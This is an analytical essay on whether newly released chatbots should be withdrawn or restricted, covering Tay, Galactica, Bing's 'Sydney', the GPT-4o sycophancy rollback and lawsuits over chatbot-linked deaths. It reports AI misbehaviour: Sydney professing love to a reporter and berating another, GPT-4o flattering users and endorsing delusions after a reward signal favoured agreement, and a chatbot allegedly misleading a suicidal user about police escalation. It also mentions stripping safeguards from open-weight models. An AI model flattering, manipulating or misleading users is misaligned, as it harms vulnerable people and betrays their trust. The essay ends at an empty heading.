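# Withdrawing or Restricting a Newly Released Chatbot: The Arguments For and Against

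## What it means to withdraw or restrict a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Critics, regulators and governments have several times asked a company to take a newly released chatbot offline or tightly restrict it. Italy's data-protection authority caused ChatGPT to be suspended in 2023, and Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, went offline in June 2026 because of a US government order. Some companies have also withdrawn their own chatbots within days of launch.

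People who want a chatbot removed usually argue that it is a defective product, that nobody can predict the harm it will do, or that schools, courts and regulators are not ready for it. Opponents of removal doubt that it works when users can switch to another chatbot. They also point to what users lose, and some argue that a society learns to live with a technology only by using it.

In public debate, people use the terms "withdrawal," "suspension," "recall" and "restriction" loosely. A withdrawal takes a chatbot or model that the public already uses out of service, by the company's choice or by order. A suspension is a withdrawal that should end once stated conditions are met. A recall is a withdrawal justified by a defect in the product, as with cars or toys. A restriction leaves the service running but limits who may use it, for what, or with which features. The EU's AI Act defines some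 of these terms differently. Under *Article 3*, "recall" covers any measure that takes a supplied system out of service or disables its use, while "withdrawal" means only keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a chatbot that people already use would therefore be closer to a recall under the Act, whatever the reason.

### From model to service

Every current chatbot runs on a model. The core of a model is its weights, the numerical parameters set during training that it uses to turn a user's words into an answer. The public cannot use a model by itself. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Companies usually also add filters, accounts and standing instructions.

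When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the phone or browser sends the text to the company's servers. The model runs there and only the answer is sent back, so the user's device never holds the model's weights. A model that works this way is called a hosted model. One hosted model can serve many products, because other firms' software can send it requests through a programming interface (an API). Closing the company's own chat app and cutting off the API are therefore separate decisions.

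Switching off a hosted model is technically simple. The company stops answering requests, which in principle takes minutes, and every user loses the model at once. Replacing one version with another takes longer. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. Free users had the old model back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The reversal took about a day, after three days in which the company noticed the problem and decided what to do.

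Because every request passes through its servers, the company can also block some users by account, declared age or country. An open-weight model offers no such control, because its developer has published the weights as files and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what can still be done after release. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, whereas the host of a closed model can give a fix to everyone.

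A developer can publish a closed model's weights but cannot later take them back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) base their advice to developers on this asymmetry in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so it comes partly from people with an interest in open release. They nonetheless accept that after publication the developer can no longer control access, monitor use or roll back a version. Users can also train the published model further and so remove its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with dangerous requests. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the framework offers no way to recall it, only defensive measures for everyone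 else to take.

The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be the main worry at the frontier. But such a group can strip the safeguards and share the altered model, so less skilled users don't have to do the hard part themselves.

Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, it is sensible to do it last. In a staged release, a developer gives access first to a few vetted users and then widens it. Z.AI had selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then offered broader access and the API, and released the weights last. Until that final stage, the company could still have changed its mind. Screening who can download the weights is weaker protection. When Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it, and within about a week someone had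 posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as VentureBeat recounted in *What Meta learned from Galactica*.

### The range of measures

Permanently removing a chatbot is the strongest intervention, and most interventions are milder. The table lists them from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | What users lose | Who can impose it | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The newest version; the earlier one returns | In practice the company | OpenAI with GPT-4o, April 2025 |
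| Feature limit | One function of the service | Company, regulator, court | Google stopping Gemini from generating images of people, February 2024 |
| Age limit | Some or all access, for minors | Company, regulator, court; an app store for downloads | Character.AI ending open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 |
| Regional block | Access from one country | Company, regulator, court; an app store for downloads | Italy's data-protection authority against DeepSeek, January 2025 |
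| Suspension | The service, until conditions are met | Company, regulator or other government body, court | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 |
| Permanent withdrawal | The service, for good | Company, regulator, court | Microsoft's Tay, 2016 |

The order is approximate. An age limit is a mild restriction for the public as a whole, but it shuts out a fifteen-year-old completely. A suspension by a national regulator is usually also a regional block, because the service stays available in other countries.

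Those who can impose these measures also have different powers. The company that hosts the model can take any of them immediately and without giving reasons. A regulator needs a suitable legal power, which may have little to do with the concern that prompted it to act. Italy's authority, for instance, regulates the handling of personal data. Courts rule on individual cases and can impose narrow restrictions. In July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some posts on the social network X by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but did not ban the chatbot itself.

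App stores have the least control over a chatbot. A store can remove an app from its catalogue, but the copies already on people's phones keep working, and so does the website. In February 2025, DeepSeek removed its app from South Korean stores on the advice of the country's privacy regulator. New downloads stopped, but existing users kept using the app.

### Two early withdrawals: Tay and Galactica

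Microsoft's Tay was an experimental Twitter chatbot meant to become "smarter" the more people talked to it. It began tweeting on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Users drew a stream of racist and sexist replies from it, and Microsoft shut it down early the next day, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot gets yanked offline after spouting racist, sexist tweets*. On Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay stayed offline apart from a brief accidental reactivation the following week.

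Galactica is the more instructive case. Meta trained this language model on material that included 48 million scientific papers, and promoted it as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. The public demo opened on 15 November 2022 (Al-Sibai, *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*). Researchers who tried it on their own subjects found that it used the right technical terms but got the details wrong. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, in The Conversation, reports their complaint that only an expert could spot the errors, which made the model useless for explaining anything to non-experts. On 17 November, the demo's third day, the team announced without giving a reason that it had "paused the demo for now" (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022).

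A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had closed the demo to make sure that people "were not misled into using it". In her view, Galactica was a research project that the public took for a product. She added that it invented facts less often than other models did. She was defending her own company's work, but what happened next gives her some support. ChatGPT was released less than two weeks after the demo closed, and it too confidently made things up, as OpenAI admitted in its announcement. It stayed up, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. This fault alone, then, does not explain why Galactica was withdrawn while ChatGPT succeeded. The makers' promises and their willingness to endure criticism seem to have mattered at least as much.

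Meta closed Galactica's demo website after three days, but the model itself remained available. The Hugging Face page for its largest version, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, still showed 701 downloads in the preceding month when it was archived in July 2026.

Neither withdrawal did much harm to users or the company, because hardly anyone had come to depend on a chatbot that was no more than three days old, and neither company was earning money from it. The two cases show that a company can act fast when it wants to, but they are poor evidence about removing a service that millions of people have built into their work.

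### Three demands that sound alike

Calls to "stop" AI can mean that companies should stop training larger models, that they should not release the next one, or that they should withdraw one already released. A training pause prevents a new model from being made, while a hold on release keeps a finished model inside the company. A withdrawal, unlike the other two, deprives people of a service they already use. The company still keeps the model's weights and remains free to train a successor.

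The best-known call, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), belongs wholly to the first kind. The institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its open letter was dated 22 March and became public on 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

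Even with full compliance, ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed online throughout the pause. The institute said two days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the request did not extend to "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market".

A pause on training was poorly suited to some of the signatories' worries, because it does nothing about current technology except perhaps give others time to deal with it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who signed, was less concerned about machines escaping human control than about the wide use of "mediocre AI," including by criminals. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, quoted him at the time as writing that "current technology already poses enormous risks that we are ill-prepared for."

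Other people made the other demands within weeks. On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Accounts of what it wanted differ. The Future of Life Institute described a request to stop new GPT releases, which is the second demand. *Rage Against the Intelligent Machines*, in Communications of the ACM, described a request to suspend the deployment of OpenAI's GPT products, which sounds much more like the third.

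Hilary Sutcliffe, who writes on the governance of technology, rejected the six-month pause as the wrong remedy in *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (2023) and called for "an immediate product recall" of the chatbots already on the market.

An argument for one of these demands may not support another. Someone who fears that a future model will escape control has a reason to stop training runs, but not obviously a reason to take today's chatbot away from a translator who relies on it. Evidence that today's chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers supports withdrawing or restricting it now, but has little bearing on whether anyone should train a bigger model.

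### What an argument for withdrawal has to settle

Anyone who wants a chatbot withdrawn has to say what harm it does and how bad the harm must be to justify removal. European law has a threshold for serious cases. *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Galactica's garbled summaries would hardly have met this threshold, but Meta closed the demo anyway. A company may withdraw its own chatbot out of embarrassment alone, but a government needs a stronger reason because it is overriding the company and its users.

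The decision should also rest on the chatbot's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. If a dozen similar services would give the same bad answer, removing one gains little. But Bengio and colleagues point out that, for open-weight releases, small increases in risk from successive models can add up to a large one. If a milder measure, such as a feature limit, would prevent most of the harm, the case for a full withdrawal has to rest on the harm that would remain.

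Withdrawals and restrictions also differ in how long they last. "Pause Giant AI Experiments," the 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months. Meta took down its Galactica demo "for now," gave no end date, and never restored it. A short suspension and an indefinite one may look identical on the first day, but they have very different effects on users and on a company deciding whether to repair the product or abandon the market.

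How long a withdrawal or restriction lasts depends on what would end it, and proposals tend to give little detail about this. Sutcliffe would keep chatbots off the market until their makers "can prove to society and regulators" that they can build safe software, with a broad coalition of citizens, academics, politicians, regulators and firms agreeing beforehand on what is acceptable. This identifies who should be consulted but doesn't provide a test that a particular chatbot could pass on a given day. Without such a test, a company can't know what to fix.

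## The argument that a chatbot is a defective product

Sutcliffe published her call for a recall on 26 April 2023. She had just watched a talk on the dangers of chatbots by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. She preferred the word "recall" to "ban" or "pause" because she thought a chatbot was simply a faulty product that should never have gone on the market. Her argument runs as follows:

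1. Chatbots have serious faults that their makers can neither explain nor prevent.
2. Companies should make sure a product is safe before they sell it, and AI companies deserve no exemption.
3. Taking the software down is simple and cheap.
4. Companies should therefore take their chatbots down at once, and keep them down until they can show that they are safe.

The faults she had in mind ranged from sexually inappropriate chatbots inside Snapchat to chemical knowledge that could help someone make nerve gas.

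Computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, had made a similar case a few weeks earlier, when Murray (2023) interviewed them for the university. Padhraic Smyth said that researchers can write down the mathematics of how a model learns but have no tools to establish what the trained model can do. He pointed out that society does not let companies sell new cars without stringent safety testing or new medicines without clinical trials. Smyth had signed the open letter calling for a pause in training, and the article calls for certification and audits before companies release more such models. Sutcliffe went further by applying the same comparison to chatbots that people were already using.

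### What counts as a defect

Sutcliffe compared her proposal with two car recalls. Toyota recalled 8.1 million cars because the accelerator pedal could catch in the floor mat, and Volkswagen recalled 11 million that it had rigged to cheat on emission standards. In both cases everybody knew what the cars were supposed to do, so engineers could identify the fault and tell when they had repaired it.

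A chatbot has no fixed function. People use the same model to draft a letter, play a villain in a story or check the dose of a medicine. Inventing things is a fault when the model does legal research, but fiction requires it.

Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries their products cause, offers a way around this difficulty. American courts commonly use two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, rely on this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI. The second is whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable danger by choosing a reasonable alternative design. Neither test requires a product to have a single purpose. A folding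 knife is defective if it closes on the user's fingers, but not merely because it can cut someone.

Under both tests, though, the defect is usually a particular feature, and a chatbot can be defective in how it handles suicidal teenagers while working well for programmers. Sutcliffe's case for recalling the whole product therefore depends on her claim that the makers cannot prevent the faults.

Sutcliffe's claim is partly right. Nobody could explain in 2023 why a model gave one answer rather than another, but she was wrong to suggest, following Harris and Raskin, that the software is "teaching itself", since a model does not rewrite its own weights while in use. The lack of an explanation does not by itself make a product unfit for sale. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they worked, because experience had shown how often they helped and harmed.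 In April 2023 nobody knew those rates for chatbots, which makes Sutcliffe's argument stronger than the comparison with anaesthetics suggests.

Makers have since shown that they can correct particular faults. OpenAI failed to catch GPT-4o's flattery before release, but removed it by restoring the earlier version. Similarly, a carmaker can recall and repair a faulty pedal, but it cannot promise that next year's model will have no faults.

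### Who has to prove what

Sutcliffe puts the burden of proof on the companies. Smyth's comparison seems to support her, but the two industries he mentions are regulated differently. In the United States, a carmaker certifies for itself that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect emerges later. Medicines are closer to what Sutcliffe wants, because a company must persuade a regulator before selling a drug. The company must show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for patients with a named condition, rather than that it is safe in general. This is why regulators approve highly toxic drugs for cancer that they would never approve for headaches.

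No company could show in this way that a chatbot is "safe for individuals and society", because the claim covers every user and every use. Even if testers held a million conversations with a chatbot and found no dangerous reply, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still give up to about 300 dangerous replies daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure. If Smyth is right that researchers cannot characterise what a trained model is able to do, a chatbot taken down for that reason could not be brought back.

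A company could meet a narrower burden of proof. A regulator could ask how often its chatbot continues a dangerous conversation with a simulated user who is fifteen and suicidal, and could set a maximum rate. It makes sense to require this evidence from the company, because outsiders cannot calculate the rate without its records of real conversations. But someone must first decide which harms count and how much of each is tolerable, and Sutcliffe put off that decision until after the recall.

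### What it costs to take a chatbot down

Sutcliffe put the cost of Toyota's recall at $3.2 billion and Volkswagen's at $18 billion. Taking chatbots down, by contrast, would only require three companies to switch off software "they are making no money out of at the moment". OpenAI had in fact started selling a paid version of ChatGPT in February 2023, but the companies' losses would still have been small.

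Sutcliffe did not account for what users would lose. Researchers later looked for lost productivity after Italians lost access to ChatGPT in spring 2023. But most users had known the chatbot for only a few months, and few are likely to have reorganised their work around it. Withdrawal in 2023 therefore probably did users little harm, though more than Sutcliffe thought.

Withdrawing a chatbot would now cause considerable disruption, mostly for the people who depend on it. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for their jobs, and other companies have built products on the same models.

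This change helps Sutcliffe in one respect. Withdrawing a product gets harder while critics wait for evidence of harm, so it may no longer be easy once they have it. But the same reasoning would justify removing any new product that is becoming popular, including harmless ones. It is a better reason to investigate early, and perhaps to release a product in stages, than to assume the product is harmful.

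### Aaronson's reply

Two months before Sutcliffe wrote, Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (2023) defended keeping chatbots in public use. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was then working at OpenAI on ways to mark AI-written text, so he had a stake in the matter, which he disclosed. He was responding to the odd behaviour of "Sydney", Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and to people who had written to him wanting such systems shut down.

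He thought it consistent to say that GPT should not exist because it works too well. He had more trouble with people who dismissed it as an unimpressive, defective product and also found it terrifying. He detected "contempt for ordinary users" in this second view, which holds that the experts know not to trust GPT but everyone else will be fooled, and that this risk outweighs anything those users might gain from it.

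Sameer Singh, another of the Irvine computer scientists, probably gave the best answer to the charge of inconsistency. He told Murray that the models are "misleadingly intelligent", good enough that people deploy them widely but less reliable than they seem. This can make them more dangerous than models that do not work at all.

The charge of contempt is harder to dismiss, since some critics do write as if only other people could be deceived. But experts are ordinary users outside their own field. The researchers who caught Galactica's errors had asked it about subjects they knew. Aaronson is still right that anyone who wants to remove a chatbot has to take into account its benefits to informed adults.

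He said that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, nobody had died as a result. The worst results so far were cheating on term papers, emotional distress and "future shock". He suggested that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until concrete harm reached at least, say, 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

Aaronson's standard is much lower than it sounds. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and 0.001% of that is 12, so a critic could accept the standard and wait for it to be met. The critic could also object that ChatGPT was less than three months old and that nobody was counting any deaths it contributed to. Such a death would look like any other until someone read the conversation.

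Aaronson's larger worry was that critics were crying wolf. If they call every rude or confidently wrong answer a "dangerous alignment failure" and demand the model's removal, the public will stop listening before the serious problems arrive. He wanted to reserve such terms for cases in which someone had suffered harm or had got help with something like fraud or propaganda. Critics can reply that this means waiting for a victim, whereas aviation authorities investigate near misses so that they don't have to wait for one. That is a good reason to study minor failures, but not to withdraw a chatbot over each of them. Aaronson's warning has some force against a demand to take down every chatbot at once, made partly because one of them was lewd.

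Aaronson's historical example was nuclear power. He wrote that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but that by burdening nuclear plants with endless bureaucracy and cost, they made societies burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause climate change. Thalidomide and leaded petrol are counterexamples, since more caution would have saved many people. The analogy also depends on there being a worse substitute, as coal was for uranium, and it isn't obvious what that would be for chatbots. Someone who loses access to one may turn to a search engine, a friend or nothing at all, and which of these is worst depends on the person. Aaronson allowed that later events might change the picture again, and he took from the episode a general distrust of confident forecasts. That distrust should also apply to a company's confidence in its release.

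He also objected on practical grounds that governments can restrict things people want only through force, as in the war on drugs, or sustained social pressure. He asked what right anyone would have to take generative AI away now that the world had tried it. The comparison with drugs is weak for a hosted model, because an order to a single company is enough and the police don't have to search users' homes.

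Curiosity motivated these arguments. Aaronson called the chatbot an alien that people should be eager to learn from, and hoped that a later model might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He admitted that he might accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions.

Part of his hope came true in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This supports building such models,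 but it is weak evidence for the value of public access, because Alpöge worked at the company and could have kept using the model after a withdrawal.

### The deaths that reached the courts

Aaronson's count of zero was soon disputed. In April 2023, two months after his essay, a 14-year-old named Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google that year, alleging that he had become addicted to the app and believed he was in love with one of its characters.

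Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). In December, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). By 1 December 2026, one San Francisco judge had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

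The plaintiffs describe different faults. Some object to a model's overall character, as in the November suits, which allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Others object to a particular failure. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law, which supports several of the families, allege that ChatGPT led a man named Joshua to believe that if he described imminent plans for suicide, the chat would be escalated for police intervention. They say he described such plans for hours, but no human reviewed the chat and nobody came. If this is true, it is a defect by almost any standard, because he relied on a safety feature that did not exist.

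In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT that, they say, helped her reduce her daily epilepsy medicine from 400 milligrams to zero before her death. No court has tested that claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

Other allegations concern what the company did rather than what the chatbot wrote. After a February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, families sued OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities, although it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Later plaintiffs allege that public-relations officials overruled the safety team's advice to refer the account, and OpenAI disputes their version of its decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In a case over a shooting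 at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence will be harder to use where its own staff had flagged the account. If the Tumbler Ridge families are right, the remedy is a better rule for calling the police, and recalling the model would not address the failure.

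The Raines' most important allegation for the defect argument is that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious their son's conversations were but did not end them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they add that the company already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This identifies a safer design that the company could have adopted. Sutcliffe argued for removal because the makers did not know how to prevent harm, whereas the Raines argue that OpenAI knew how and did not do it. Stronger evidence for the Raines' claim would therefore support compelling OpenAI to repair the chatbot, but weaken the case for withdrawing it altogether.

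### What the courts have decided

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the most detailed ruling in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The defendants argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims.

Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In lawsuits blaming a killing on a video game, for instance, judges have held that the game's content is not a product. The Florida judge therefore held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She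 also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech.

The distinction is useful but will be hard to apply to a chatbot. Age checks are clearly part of the app's design. A tendency to agree with the user also results from design, since it comes from training, but users encounter it only in the text the chatbot produces.

The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. She made no finding about why Sewell died, and the parties later settled. A federal ruling on the killing of Suzanne Adams is even weaker evidence about the merits. Her heirs are suing in a California state court, and her son's estate is suing separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or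 pause the federal suit because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims.

At the start of December 2026, a central question in the coordinated California cases was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI maintains that it is a service. If so, the stricter rules on products would not apply, but OpenAI could still face some other kinds of claims. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had provided professional services and practised law without a licence, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. None of these rulings is a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

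### Causation and rates

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows what a jury would have to decide. The company calls the death a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reported.

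Edelson has the stronger argument in this last exchange. If a company can foresee that distressed teenagers will use its product, a clause forbidding them to do so does little to protect them. The hundred referrals matter more, but they don't settle the question, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous help in the next.

These cases are unusually well documented because the conversation logs record what the person wrote and what the chatbot answered, in order. The logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A civil court does not need certainty about this and can hold a company liable when its product was one substantial cause among several, though the verdict would concern only one person.

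We also cannot infer from the number of lawsuits how often chatbots cause deaths. Around nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, there would be 900 more deaths a year, most of which would never reach a court, because the family would have to find the conversations, connect them with the death and hire a lawyer. If chatbots lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 900 fewer deaths a year, but the prevented deaths would not appear in any lawsuit. Thirty-three suits, some of which do not involve a death, are compatible with either possibility.

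To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar users with and without a chatbot, or before and after a change in how it handles a crisis. The companies hold most of the data for this.

Regulators can demand a repair without waiting for such a study. When airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata began to explode and kill drivers, regulators had them replaced without first asking whether airbags prevented more deaths than they caused, although they plainly did. Similarly, one well-documented, avoidable death can be enough to justify requiring a company to change how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. The overall balance of harm and benefit does matter, however, in deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot altogether.

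So far, only narrower changes have followed the lawsuits. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alert them if a child seems to be in distress. In another case, a woman feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Other users kept their access.

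## The argument from harms that cannot be predicted

Most of the people suing OpenAI can point to a death or an injury and to a conversation that came before it. Another argument for withdrawal needs neither a victim nor a known fault. Its premise is ignorance: nobody can tell what a new chatbot will do to the people who use it, so the best time to remove it is before they rely on it. In steps:

1. Tests before release miss important behaviour.
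2. Some harms spread quickly, and some are irreversible.
3. The longer people use a chatbot, the more they depend on it and the more a withdrawal costs.
4. A company or government should therefore withdraw a new chatbot early, while this is still cheap, and should not wait for proof of harm.

Sameer Singh came close to this view in 2023. He told Murray that people were adopting language models faster than researchers could analyse them, which could have "catastrophic consequences because of how ingrained these models might become". But he did not call for a withdrawal. He also did not sign the open letter asking for a pause in training, because he thought it paid too little attention to concrete dangers and workable plans.

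### Bing's "Sydney"

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chat mode, which it described as an "AI copilot for the web" (Microsoft, 2023). The chat mode ran on OpenAI's GPT technology and was codenamed Sydney internally. Within two weeks, users had published unexpected conversations with it, and Aaronson listed some of the most notable. The chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, kept returning to the subject, and explained at length why his wife could not love him as it did. It berated a Washington Post reporter after he revealed that he planned to publish their exchange. It also argued with users about what year it was.

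In an account of its approach that April, Microsoft (2023) said that it had used "state-of-the-art methods" before release to identify and measure potential harms. But the trouble appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's blog post about the first week. Microsoft explained that in a very long session the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. A tester who asks one question about flights and checks the answer would see neither problem.

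People also used the chatbot in a way that Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision". Microsoft had built a search tool, but found that some people were chatting with it for entertainment, a few of them for two hours at a time. 71% of users gave Bing's answers a thumbs-up, but an overall score like this hardly changes when a small number of very long conversations go badly wrong.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns (a turn is a question and its reply) and each user to fifty turns a day. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the change to incidents in which researchers and journalists had made the chatbot "emotional" or got it to reveal internal information. The limit had little effect on most users. A second Microsoft post, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that about 1% of conversations had 50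 or more messages and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. People who enjoyed long chats complained on social media. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns a session and sixty a day and planned to allow a hundred a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

Sydney is good evidence that tests can miss striking behaviour, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The worst known harm was distress, which is why Aaronson used the episode to warn against crying wolf. Microsoft was able to keep the service running by limiting the length of conversations. The fault was also unusually easy to detect because the chatbot declared its love to a newspaper journalist, whereas a lonely person might have told nobody about the same conversation.

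Microsoft may not have been surprised. Gary Marcus asked at the time, "what did they know, and when did they know it?" If the company saw such conversations before the launch and went ahead anyway, the case belongs with the defective products, because the company already knew about the fault.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

The flattering version of GPT-4o is better documented, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its failure. It also affected far more people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that some users said the new version supported outright delusions.

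The fault came from the way OpenAI trains its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, and the company scores them with several "reward signals", which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal could reward agreement. OpenAI had also made other changes, each of which looked like an improvement on its own. It believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

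The company then put the new version through its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, though staff also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Only some of the expert staff who chatted with the model noticed that its behaviour felt "slightly off", and the testers' main worry was its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this unease against the good test results and the users' response, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

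None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Yet staff had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, so the harm was predictable. This supports the complaint that companies release chatbots without testing for faults they already know about, which is narrower than the complaint supported by the argument from ignorance. The obvious remedy is to test for those faults. OpenAI said that it would add a test for sycophancy and would in future let behaviour problems block a release even when the test metrics were good.

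OpenAI had been slower to see how its users were changing. It wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. Flattery matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. When OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, no test could have measured the effect of a habit that many users had yet to form. This is stronger evidence for unpredictability than the failed checks, because the public's habits develop only after a model is released, and partly because of it.

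### Collingridge's dilemma

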